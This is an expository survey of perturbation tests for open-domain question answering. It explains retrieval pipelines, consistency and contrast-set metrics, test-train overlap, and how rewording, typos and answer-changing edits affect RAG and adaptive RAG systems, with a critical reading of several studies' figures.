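# Perturbation Tests for Open-Domain Question Answering: Consistency, Contrast Sets and Adversarial Training Data

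## How open-domain question answering works and what a perturbation test asks

Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. A system has to find the answer in a large text collection such as Wikipedia, produce it from what a language model retained in training, or combine the two. Researchers usually measure progress by accuracy on a held-out set of questions. They can also run a perturbation test, in which they make a small, controlled change to a question, or to the text the system reads, and check whether the answer changes exactly when it should.

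### From question to answer

Take the question "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon?" In the common retrieve-then-read design, a retriever first picks a few passages from the collection, and a reader then produces an answer from them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built a version that much later work tests, the dense passage retriever (DPR). They cut English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned every passage, ahead of time, into a vector of 768 numbers. When a question arrives, a second network turns it into a vector of the same length, and the system ranks passages by the dot product of the two:

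sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the network that encodes the question q, and E_P is the network that encodes the passage p. Training raises this product for a question paired with a passage that answers it, relative to the same question paired with other passages. The best-scoring passages, usually 20 to 100, go to the reader. In DPR's original set-up, the reader scores each passage for relevance and scores the word sequences inside it as possible answers. It then returns the best sequence from the best passage, which in this example should be "Neil Armstrong".

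The older alternative, BM25, ranks passages by weighted word overlap with the question, so it has trouble when the wording differs. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", for which a useful passage describes Sauron as a "villain" without using the words "bad guy". Vectors can place the two expressions close together. But questions about the first and the second person to walk on the Moon are also close in wording and topic, and a retriever that is good at matching different phrasings may fail to distinguish them.

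Today the reader is usually a language model that writes its answer freely with the retrieved passages in its input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Two related tasks leave out parts of this pipeline. In reading comprehension, the passage comes with the question, so the system retrieves nothing. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, describe the source of evidence in open-domain question answering as a choice of the system's designer, not part of the task. The other task is closed-book question answering, as Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named their set-up in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* The model receives only the question and has to rely on parametric knowledge, meaning what it retains from training.

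Adaptive RAG falls between the two because the system decides when to search. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of making that decision. DRAGIN triggers a search when internal signals, such as the probabilities of the words the model is producing, indicate uncertainty. With Search-o1, the model writes its own search queries partway through generating an answer. Both methods add a step that can fail before any retrieval happens.

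### The datasets and the scores

Two datasets recur in this literature, and they differ in who asked the questions. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and wrote questions whose answers they could highlight in the text, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs for reading comprehension. *Natural Questions* (NQ; Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) starts from real Google queries of eight words or more. For each query, an annotator looked for an answer on a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, marking a long answer (typically a paragraph) and, where possible, a short one. Annotators found a short or yes/no answer for only 36% of the examples.

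NQ was released with a Wikipedia page for each question. Lee and colleagues turned it into an open-domain dataset by discarding the pages and keeping only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. They also made an open version of SQuAD, but it fits the task less well because many SQuAD questions make sense only alongside the paragraph they were written about.

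Three scores do most of the work:

- Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring details such as punctuation and articles. If the only reference is "Neil Armstrong", the answer "Armstrong" gets no credit.
- F1 gives partial credit for shared words, as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). With "movement of the monsoon trough" as the reference, "monsoon trough" has precision 1 and recall 0.5 once the article is dropped, so its F1 is 0.67.
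- Recall@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. If that holds for 78 questions out of 100 with 20 passages each, Recall@20 is 78%.

The monsoon example comes from Rajpurkar and colleagues, who found that people answering SQuAD questions reached 86.8% F1 but only 77.0% EM. The gap arose mostly because people included or left out inessential words, which EM penalizes even though such differences have little to do with knowledge.

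Language models that answer in whole sentences would fare even worse, so some recent studies count an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in the output. Jang and colleagues use this rule. So do Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) in *NanoKnow*, although they still call the score exact match. The looser rule is a problem for perturbation tests because a model that answers "Neil Armstrong, followed by Buzz Aldrin" passes whether the question was about the first person or the second.

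### Why an ordinary test score can mislead

An ordinary test set normally comes from the same source as the training set and is built by the same procedure, so both contain whatever regularities that procedure left behind. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, started from the resulting problem that a model can score well by recognising patterns that happen to be predictive on most test examples, without handling the harder cases.

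Which retriever performs better depends partly on how the questions were collected, as the results of Karpukhin and colleagues show. On NQ, DPR reached a Recall@20 of 78.4%, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD the order reversed, with 63.2% for a DPR trained on SQuAD and 68.8% for BM25. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that this was because SQuAD's question writers had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which favours word matching, and because the questions cover only some 500 articles.

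Test questions can also recur in the training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, measured this for NQ, TriviaQA (trivia questions from the web) and WebQuestions (questions from a search engine). Using string matching, they found that 63.6% of NQ test questions had an answer that also occurred as an answer in training, compared with 71.7% for TriviaQA and 57.9% for WebQuestions. To find repeated questions, three expert annotators compared 1,000 test questions from each dataset with training questions that had similar answers. They found a training question with the same meaning and the same answer for 32.5% of the NQ sample, 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample and 27.5% of the WebQuestions sample.

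Most of the repeats were hardly disguised. In a closer look at 100 of them, 81 differed by only a word or two. The test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall", for instance, had a twin in the training data that put "the movie" where the test question has the band's name. Splitting the NQ test set by overlap then gave very different pictures of the same systems (all figures are EM, in per cent):

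| System | All test questions | Question recurs in training | Only the answer recurs | Answer does not recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads 100 retrieved passages together) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR with its reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

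The system in the bottom row only finds the most similar training question and copies its answer, yet it scored slightly higher than BART, a language model trained on the same question-answer pairs. Lewis and colleagues point out that memorisation does not explain all of the fall in scores from left to right. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to recur, so the last column has a higher share of obscure ones. Even so, the average of 41.3 obscures how much that system's accuracy varies, from about seven in ten when it has seen the question before to about two in ten when it has not seen even the answer.

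These systems are outdated, but the worry about their training questions now applies to the much larger body of text used to pretrain language models. Gu and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 97 million web documents, for passages that answer questions from the two datasets. They found one for 66.2% of 3,610 NQ questions and 70.9% of 10,570 SQuAD questions. This isn't simply cheating, since a language model has to get its knowledge from somewhere, but it makes a correct answer harder to interpret. On the NQ questions whose answers were in the corpus, a 2.2-billion-parameter nanochat model (from a family of small open models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu) scored 25.0% from memory and 50.3% with an answer-bearing passage in its input. So when such a model answers correctly with a passage in its input, we can't tell from the score alone whether it needed the passage.

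### What an edit can reveal

A perturbation test gets around part of this by comparing a system with itself. Suppose a system correctly answers "Neil Armstrong" to the Moon question. An answer-preserving edit rewords the question so that the correct answer stays the same. An answer-changing edit alters it so that a different answer becomes correct. After either edit the system's answer may stay or move, which gives four cases:

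| Edited question | Correct answer now | System's answer now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who walked on the Moon before anyone else? | Neil Armstrong | Neil Armstrong | Rightly stays |
| Who walked on the Moon before anyone else? | Neil Armstrong | Buzz Aldrin | Oversensitivity |
| Who was the second person to walk on the Moon? | Buzz Aldrin | Neil Armstrong | Overstability |
| Who was the second person to walk on the Moon? | Buzz Aldrin | Buzz Aldrin | Rightly moves |

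A system is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, and overstable if it keeps its answer when the correct answer changes. To pass the answer-changing edit, a system must give the new correct answer, not just a different one. A system that switched from Armstrong to Pete Conrad, the third person on the Moon, would have responded to the edit but still got the question wrong.

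Testing for only one of the two errors is risky, because a crude system can avoid either one by making the other. The nearest-question system would look steady under many rewordings, since a light paraphrase of a training question still matches that question and returns its answer. But if "first" were changed to "second", the system would probably still retrieve the training question about Armstrong. The overlap figures matter here because a repeated test question and an answer-changing edit can both differ from a training question by one word, and an ordinary test set with many repeats rewards systems for ignoring that word.

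Overstability also has a wider meaning. Jia and Liang introduced the contrast with a pair of sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. They call a model overly stable if it treats the two as equivalent. If a tester adds "Buzz Aldrin was the second person to walk on the Moon" to a passage about Armstrong's first step, the correct answer to the original question is unchanged. A system that switches its answer to Aldrin looks oversensitive in the table, which classifies only what happened to the answer. Jia and Liang would still blame overstability because they are diagnosing the cause, which is that the system failed to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

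An edit to the question can cause errors at every stage of the pipeline. The retriever may return much the same passages as before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, found an overlap of about 70% between the passages DPR retrieved for a question and for a slightly edited version with a different answer. They traced this to DPR's training, which compares questions with passages but never with other questions. Shared passages are not necessarily an error, since an article on Apollo 11 may well name both astronauts. Checking whether the retrieved text contains the answer to the edited question shows whether the retriever failed. If the answer is missing, it did, even if the model answers correctly from memory. The reader has failed if the text contains the answer and the final answer is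 still wrong.

In adaptive RAG, the system's decision whether to search should be tested separately from its answer. Jang and colleagues call a system overconfident when it skips a search it needed and underconfident when it runs one it didn't need. They count a search as needed if the model can't answer correctly without retrieval. When people reworded questions without changing their meaning, QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, changed its decision in up to 55% of cases. Such a change may only add an unnecessary search and leave the final answer the same, so a test that checks only answers can miss it.

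Editing the passage isolates the reader, provided the tester supplies the passage directly and bypasses retrieval. It also changes which answer counts as correct. If someone replaces Armstrong's name with Aldrin's in a reading comprehension passage, the expected answer becomes Aldrin, even though that is false, because answers are judged only against the passage. Zhang and colleagues note that an edited open-domain question instead needs an answer that is true in the world. This makes good answer-changing edits harder to produce for open-domain questions, including those in contrast sets, which group a test example with small edits of it that typically change the answer.

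Training data can also be edited, in this case to change what the retriever or the reader learns to treat as equivalent. The edits add reworded questions with the same answer, or near-identical questions with different answers. The model then has to be tested on edits it did not train on to check that it learned the intended distinction, since it can memorise altered examples as easily as the originals.

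## How consistency is scored

Once a tester has edited a set of examples, the simplest score is accuracy on the edited versions. Jia and Liang defined this for reading comprehension as adversarial accuracy. Ordinary accuracy averages a score v, in their case F1, over N examples, each with a passage p, a question q and a correct answer a:

Acc(f) = (1/N) Σ v(f(p, q), a)

Here f is the system. For adversarial accuracy, an editing procedure called the adversary first turns each example into a new one, (p′, q′, a′):

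Adv(f) = (1/N) Σ v(f(p′, q′), a′)

Jia and Liang require that the new example be close to the original and that a person accept a′ as its correct answer. The adversary may query the system. Their main adversary tries up to five added sentences and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so a system scores well only if it answers well with each of them.

### Scoring examples in groups

Adversarial accuracy leaves out whether the system got the original right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, instead score a whole contrast set at once, and a system gets credit only if every answer in it is right:

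contrast consistency = sets with every answer right ÷ all sets

Their reported figures count the original as a member of the set. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, use a conditional version, which they call pairwise consistency:

pairwise consistency = P(edited question right | original question right)

The following made-up example has four pairs of questions, with the edit in brackets:

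| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First (second) person to walk on the Moon | Both right | Both right |
| Capital of Australia (Austria) | Both right | Both right |
| Year the First (Second) World War ended | Both right | Only the original right |
| Author of *Emma* (*Evelina*) | Both wrong | Only the edit right |

Systems A and B each answer three of the four originals and three of the four edits correctly, so both have 75% accuracy on each set. Contrast consistency is 75% for A and 50% for B. Pairwise consistency excludes pairs whose original the system got wrong, so B scores 2 out of 3 and A scores 3 out of 3, even though A gets neither author right. A system that answered only one original correctly, along with its edit, would also score 100%, so pairwise consistency should be reported with accuracy on the originals.

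A consistency score also depends on what counts as a pair. Paranjape and colleagues applied their score to a set of adversarial questions that had no originals, so they paired each one with a random question about the same passage. The result measures whether a system that answers one question about a passage can also answer another, which is a looser test than changing a word or two in a question.

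*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also applies the all-or-nothing rule to rewordings. The paper defines the reliability gap as the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording minus the share it answers correctly in every wording. It treats the first share as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, though lucky guesses also count towards it.

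All of these scores depend on the number of versions of each question. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its contrast consistency will be 81% with two questions per set, 59% with five and 35% with ten. The reliability gap also widens as versions are added, because each new wording gives the system another chance to fail and another chance to guess right. Gardner and colleagues use one edit per set for some datasets and almost five on average for another, so their consistency figures can't be compared across datasets.

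Taking the worst result across several versions of an example lowers human scores too. In Jia and Liang's tests, crowdworkers scored 92.6 F1 on unedited SQuAD examples. They scored 79.5 when only the worst result from up to five edited versions counted, and 89.2 when one randomly chosen sentence was added. Jia and Liang point out that if five groups had seen the same unedited example, at least one would probably have made a mistake too.

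### What a consistency of 78.8% means

PERSPECTRUM is a dataset in which a system decides whether a statement supports or opposes a claim. Gardner and colleagues negated the claims, one edit per set, and tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. It scored 90.3% on the originals and 85.7% on the edits, with a contrast consistency of 78.8%. The two accuracies largely determine the consistency score, so it adds little evidence that the model can follow most of the edits. If both accuracies describe the same items, consistency must be between 90.3 + 85.7 − 100 = 76.0% and 85.7%. Independent errors would give 0.903 × 0.857 = 77.4%.

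There are 217 sets, so under the same assumption we can recover the counts:

| | Edit right | Edit wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 171 | 25 |
| Original wrong | 15 | 6 |

If the two answers were independent, we would expect both to be right in 168 sets. The model got both right in 171, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Pairwise consistency would be 171 ÷ 196 = 87.2%, barely above the 85.7% accuracy on all edits. So knowing that the model got the original right barely helps us predict whether it will get the edit right.

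This assumption may be wrong. The appendix reports that 217 edited examples form 217 sets, but not which originals the 90.3% covers. That figure matches a whole number of originals (196 out of 217), but so would about one in five percentages picked at random. The same study's results on IMDb film reviews give another reason for caution. The model scored 93.8% on originals and 84.2% on edits, which implies a consistency of at least 78.0%, but the reported value is 77.8%. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, so either the figures describe different reviews or one of them is slightly off.

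For one dataset, the appendix reports accuracy on the same items before and after the edit. Gardner and colleagues tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, on 150 sentences and one edit of each. Its accuracy was 64.7% before the edit and 46.0% after it. If its errors on the two versions were independent, its consistency would be 29.8%, but it was only 17.3%. We'd expect this shortfall from overstability, since a system that keeps its answer can't get both versions right. Gardner and colleagues likewise concluded that the parser could hardly ever change its analysis in response to the edited words. Comparing consistency with the product of the two accuracies is therefore more informative than consistency alone, provided both accuracies come from the paired items.

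### Questions implied by an answer

A tester can also check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote rules that turn a question and its answer into a second question whose answer follows from them. For example, if the answer to "When did Zhenjin die?" is 1285, then the answer to "Who died in 1285?" is Zhenjin. One SQuAD system got the first question right but answered "Kublai" to the second.

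implication consistency = implied questions answered as implied ÷ implied questions scored

This score depends on the implications being valid. To check this, Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer the implied questions using only the original question and answer. For SQuAD, the workers could answer 95% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were correct. They attempted only 4% of control questions about the same passages. Four SQuAD systems had average consistency scores between 70.9% and 72.9%. The most accurate system, with an F1 of 81.5, scored 3.6 points higher than the least accurate on ordinary questions and 0.1 points higher on implied ones.

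These implications hold for a given passage, but many fail in open-domain question answering. Zhenjin was not the only person who died in 1285, so a system that searches all of Wikipedia could correctly name someone else. To use the method there, a tester would have to keep only implied questions with a single true answer, or add the missing context to the others.

### Comparing answers and searches across rewordings

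The scores so far all require a correct answer to compare with. Jang and colleagues add two that compare a system's answers with each other. A neural network turns each answer into a vector e, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. For rewording type v and question i:

similarity(v) = (1/N) Σ cos(e(i, v), e(i, original))

Diversity is 1 − cos averaged over all pairs of versions of a question, including the original, and then over all questions. A consistent system has high similarity and low diversity.

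A system that answers "Paris" to every question also gets a perfect consistency score. The same problem affects any score that only counts distinct answers, as *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) acknowledges for its own count of the options a model picks over six wordings of a multiple-choice question. Similarity also depends on phrasing and length. "Neil Armstrong" and a full sentence naming Armstrong are the same answer but have different vectors, while two sentences that differ only in the astronaut's name may have similar ones. In the experiments of Jang and colleagues, the full output of Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN on questions that require several facts ran to 177 tokens for the original wording and 268 for misspelled versions. If any of that difference carries over into the answers being compared, it lowers similarity even when the system's claims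 stay the same.

Two further scores cover the cost of adaptive RAG. If c(i, v) is the number of searches for version v of question i, and c(i, 0) the number for the original, then

relative error(v) = (1/N) Σ |c(i, v) − c(i, 0)| ÷ max(1, c(i, 0))

A system that goes from two searches to four has a relative error of 1, as does one that goes from two to none. The other score, coefficient-of-variation robustness (CVR), uses all versions at once:

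CVR = (1/N) Σ 1 ÷ (1 + s(i)/m(i))

where m(i) is the mean number of searches across the versions of question i and s(i) is their standard deviation. CVR is 1 if the number never changes. With one search for one wording and three for another, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the question contributes 0.67. Jang and colleagues apply both formulas to calls to the language model as well. Neither shows whether the searches were needed, and a system that always searches five times gets a perfect score.

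### When the matching rule is wrong

Any score that depends on marking answers right or wrong is affected by errors in the marking rule. Gardner and colleagues count an answer taken from a passage as correct if its F1 is above 0.8. The earlier answer "monsoon trough" has an F1 of 0.67, so it would fail, and so would its whole set. If a rule wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers at random, a perfect system would score 95% on single questions but only 77% on sets of five.

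For SQuAD, Ribeiro and colleagues instead accepted any overlap with the implied answer. Under that rule, "Kublai Khan" would pass when the right answer is "Genghis Khan", which is a serious weakness in a test meant to catch systems that confuse similar names.

One check is to score the same outputs under two rules, as Jang and colleagues did for Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN on SQuAD. When people reworded the questions, the share of outputs containing the reference answer fell from 29.2% to 17.0%, a relative drop of 42%. F1 fell from 0.352 to 0.260, a relative drop of 26%. Rewording lowered both scores, but the size of the drop depended considerably on the rule.

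Finer labels can make consistency scores harder to interpret. Faghih and colleagues label factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across all wordings. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the mismatch rate was 21.8%. The model answered 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and "correct" was the most common label for 6.8%. So at most 15.9 percentage points of the mismatch involve a correct answer, and at least 5.9 points are switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. The rate also misses switches from one wrong name to another, since both answers are labelled "incorrect".

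### Separating the edit from ordinary variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. Two runs will then differ in correctness 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A tester who runs the original once and the rewording once has the same 32% chance of seeing a difference, and may blame the rewording. To avoid this, the tester can first repeat the identical question and measure how often the result changes.

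With several runs of every wording, the tester can split up the variation in scores:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of a question + variance between runs of one wording

*Brittlebench* (2026) sets out this division. Its experiments have only one run per wording, so it can't separate the last two terms and treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which uses survey questions with no correct answer, measures the two separately. It takes the standard deviation over ten random seeds with the wording fixed, and over 30 wordings at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. It leaves the seed figure undefined when a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid responses remain, because a zero would make refusal look like perfect stability.

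Run-to-run variation can be larger than variation between prompts. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs accounted for 33.7% of the variance in how much the models produced, and differences between prompts accounted for 4.2%. Factual questions leave less room for variation, so the proportions are probably different for question answering, but they still need to be measured.

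Faghih and colleagues avoid the problem by using deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice. Jang and colleagues instead sampled at temperature 0.7 and ran their main experiments three times. For Llama-3.1-8B with DRAGIN on SQuAD, accuracy was 28.8% on original questions and 17.2% on human rewordings, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But individual answers can change between runs even when average accuracy is steady, so these figures don't measure how similar two answers to the identical question would be. Jang and colleagues also measured how often rewording changed the decision whether to search, at different temperatures. It did so in 44.6% of SQuAD cases at temperature 0 and 45.5% at 0.7, which suggests that sampling was not the main cause.

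Even without randomness, a model may be so close to a tie between two answers that almost any edit changes its choice. This makes it hard to attribute a changed answer to the meaning of an edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. They propose paraphrasing each question so that about the same share of its tokens changes as in the edit under study, then testing whether the edit has a larger effect. When they applied this method to an earlier medical benchmark that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

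The same control would suit answer-changing edits in open-domain question answering. If replacing "first" with "second" changes a system's answer no more often than an equal-sized rewording that keeps the correct answer the same, the changes are weak evidence that the system distinguished the two questions.

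## Rewording the question without changing its answer

People who want the same fact rarely phrase their question the same way, so many perturbation tests reword the question while keeping its answer the same. Jang and colleagues took 500 questions from each of six datasets and automatically generated six versions of each question. The table illustrates their method with the question "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?"

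| Edit | Tool | How the new version begins |
|---|---|---|
| Less formal | GPT-5-mini | "Yo, quick one — who's the kid of" |
| Less readable | GPT-5-mini | "By whom is the progeny of" |
| Statement | GPT-5-mini | "I want to know who is" |
| Command | GPT-5-mini | "Name the child of" |
| Spelling errors | nlpaug, a program that corrupts text | "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme" |
| Grammar errors | GPT-5-mini, checked with a grammar tool | "Who are the childs of" |

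Most questions in three of the datasets (NQ, TriviaQA and SQuAD) ask for a single fact. The other three (2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) have multi-hop questions, which require a system to combine several facts. Twelve volunteers also rewrote 100 questions from each dataset, giving two human versions of each question.

In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) made questions more polite. They also translated questions into Afrikaans and back, which tends to disturb the sentence structure. *RARE* (2025) separates surface edits, such as typos and synonyms, from edits that need a language model, such as changes of grammar.

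Tests that reword questions predate RAG. In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin searched for simple replacement rules, such as turning "What is" into "What's", that keep a question's meaning but change a model's answer. Gan and Ng paraphrased SQuAD questions in 2019, and NoiseQA (2021) imitated errors from keyboards, speech recognition and machine translation. In ParaRel, also from 2021, Elazar and colleagues expressed the same fact in several fill-in-the-blank sentences and found that language models of the time, answering from memory, often completed them inconsistently. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhuang and Zuccon with showing that misspellings disrupt dense retrievers built on BERT, a 2018 language model.

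### From a misspelt name to a wrong answer

One test question from Cao and colleagues was "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" Translating it into Afrikaans and back produced "What company is producing HMS Blankey?", with a letter missing from the ship's name. We can trace the effect of that missing letter through a retrieve-then-read system, using made-up word pieces and ranks.

1. A dense retriever's network doesn't read whole words. It splits rare ones into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so "Blankney" might become "blank" and "ney", while "Blankey" becomes "blank" and "ey". Each piece has its own learned vector, so the missing letter replaces one input with another.
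2. The network combines all the pieces into one question vector. Because one piece has changed, the whole vector shifts, perhaps towards passages about other ships.
3. The passage that names the builder drops from third place to thirtieth. If the system gives the reader only five passages, the reader doesn't receive it.
4. The reader now has a misspelt name and five passages about other ships. It may give the builder of one of those ships, or answer from memory.

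Cao and colleagues' measurements support the third step. Typos reduced the Recall@5 of Contriever, a dense retriever from 2021, by a relative 22.2%, but its Recall@100 by only 12.0%. So in many cases the useful passage was still in the top 100, but below the top 5.

BM25 fails differently. It gives rare words the most weight, but "Blankey" doesn't match "Blankney", so it has to rank passages by other words, such as "HMS" and "company". The typo doesn't change the scores of those other words, whereas it can shift a dense retriever's entire question vector. This may be why Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, found that typos hurt BM25 less than two dense retrievers. Their typos could fall on any word outside a protected list of common words. A test that misspelt only names might favour the dense retrievers.

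### Adaptive RAG on reworded questions

Jang and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They combined each with the two adaptive methods described earlier, DRAGIN and Search-o1. Most of their experiments used BM25. In their main example, QwQ-32B with Search-o1 fell from 63.4% to 50.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when the questions contained spelling errors. Averages over three runs show a similar drop (all figures are the percentage of outputs containing the reference answer):

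| Version of the question | QwQ-32B, Search-o1, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, DRAGIN, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, DRAGIN, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.2 | 41.0 | 68.3 |
| Less formal | 59.4 | 29.3 | 66.2 |
| Less readable | 63.9 | 40.5 | 64.7 |
| Statement | 63.4 | 38.8 | 64.3 |
| Command | 63.7 | 39.4 | 66.1 |
| Spelling errors | 49.0 | 21.2 | 60.5 |
| Grammar errors | 60.9 | 38.9 | 66.0 |
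| Human rewrite | 57.5 | 23.8 | 56.2 |

Turning a question into a statement or a command made little difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but spelling errors cut Llama's accuracy there almost in half. The program that added the errors changed the text heavily, misspelling five of the twelve words in the example about the film director. Spelling errors also reduced accuracy when the retriever was Contriever instead of BM25. On the same dataset, the accuracy of QwQ-32B with Search-o1 fell from 59.2% to 45.8%.

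The human rewrites in the last row are harder to compare with the originals, because the two rows do not seem to cover the same questions. People rewrote only 100 questions per dataset. An average accuracy over three runs of 100 questions must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point, such as 62.0% or 62.3%, so the 62.2% for the originals must come from a different number of questions. That figure is consistent with three runs of 500 questions, and the 57.5% for human rewrites is consistent with three runs of 200 rewrites. The table therefore appears to compare all 500 originals with rewrites of only 100 of them.

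This matters most for small differences. If a system answers 62.2% of 500 questions correctly, its score on a random 100 of them will typically differ from that by four or five points. So QwQ-32B's gap of 4.7 points could come entirely from which questions people rewrote. Llama's gap of 17.2 points is too large for this to be likely. The same mismatch affects the earlier SQuAD result for Llama with DRAGIN, and the small standard deviations between runs don't capture it. Jang and colleagues also scored originals and rewrites on matching questions, and the human versions still did worse on most datasets, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

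Some of the NQ results also look wrong. For Llama with Search-o1, the reported similarity between answers to the original and reworded questions is exactly 1.000 for four of the six machine edits. This would mean the answers were identical, which is implausible when the model's output is partly random. Its accuracy, averaged over three runs, also differed between original questions (33.4%) and misspelt ones (29.7%). The most likely explanation is a data-processing mistake.

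For up to 55% of questions, as noted earlier, human rewrites changed QwQ-32B's decision about whether to search. That figure appears to count a question if either of its two rewrites changed the decision. If so, the average rate for a single rewrite is between 27.5%, if only one rewrite changed the decision for each counted question, and 55%, if both did.

Jang and colleagues trace the errors on multi-hop questions to the model's intermediate search queries. In one example, the question was which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* or *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. The model's first two searches were successful and nearly identical for the original question and a human rewrite. From the third search onwards, those for the rewrite returned no useful evidence, and the fourth was for a Korean film director.

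The proposed explanation is a causal chain in which terse human wording changes the search queries, the new queries miss the evidence, and the answers get worse. For human rewrites with Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, longer questions tended to produce search queries closer to the original ones, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The correlation between this closeness and the rate of missed evidence was −0.35. These figures fit the proposed chain but leave most of the variation unexplained. A stronger correlation of −0.75 links changes in the queries to changes in the retrieved passages, which is unsurprising because different queries tend to retrieve different passages. To show causation, a tester could restore the original queries partway through and check whether the answers recover.

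### Which edits hurt most

Cao and colleagues tested ordinary RAG, which searches for every question. They used 5,000 questions from each of four datasets, including PopQA and EntityQuestions, which ask simple questions about named people and things, and MS MARCO, which comes from Bing searches. The table gives the relative drop in the share of outputs containing the reference answer, in per cent, averaged over nine language models that used a retriever called ModernBERT Embed:

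| Edit | PopQA | NQ | MS MARCO | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Afrikaans and back | 33.9 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| Less readable | 18.2 | 15.2 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| Typos | 20.6 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Less formal | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| More polite | 8.6 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 4.1 |

Translation did the most damage on every dataset, and politeness did among the least. Harder wording reduced performance by 14 to 18% here, but it made almost no difference on 2WikiMultiHopQA when Jang and colleagues tested it with the same rewriting instructions. The two studies differ in their datasets, retrievers and rewriting models, so we can't tell which of these is responsible. A ranking of edits from one system may therefore not apply to another.

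The ranking also depends on how testers mark the answers. Making NQ questions more polite lowered the containment score by 4.7%, but exact match by 44.6%. Cao and colleagues suggest that polite questions sometimes lead to wordier answers, which exact match penalizes. Containment may exaggerate drops too. When MS MARCO questions were worded informally, the containment score of the open model Qwen2.5-72B fell by 20.7%, but its score fell by only 4.1% when GPT-5-mini judged the answers. Much of the larger drop may therefore reflect how the answers were phrased. The effect of translation on PopQA varied less with the marking method, as the same model lost 33.7% under containment and 35.6% under the judge.

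Results on typos are hard to compare across studies because testers add typos at different rates. Li and colleagues misspelt one word per question. Perçin and colleagues altered 10% or 25% of the words, and Cao and colleagues gave each word a 20% chance of an error. Question length also matters, because one changed word is a sixth of a six-word question but a small part of a paragraph-long one.

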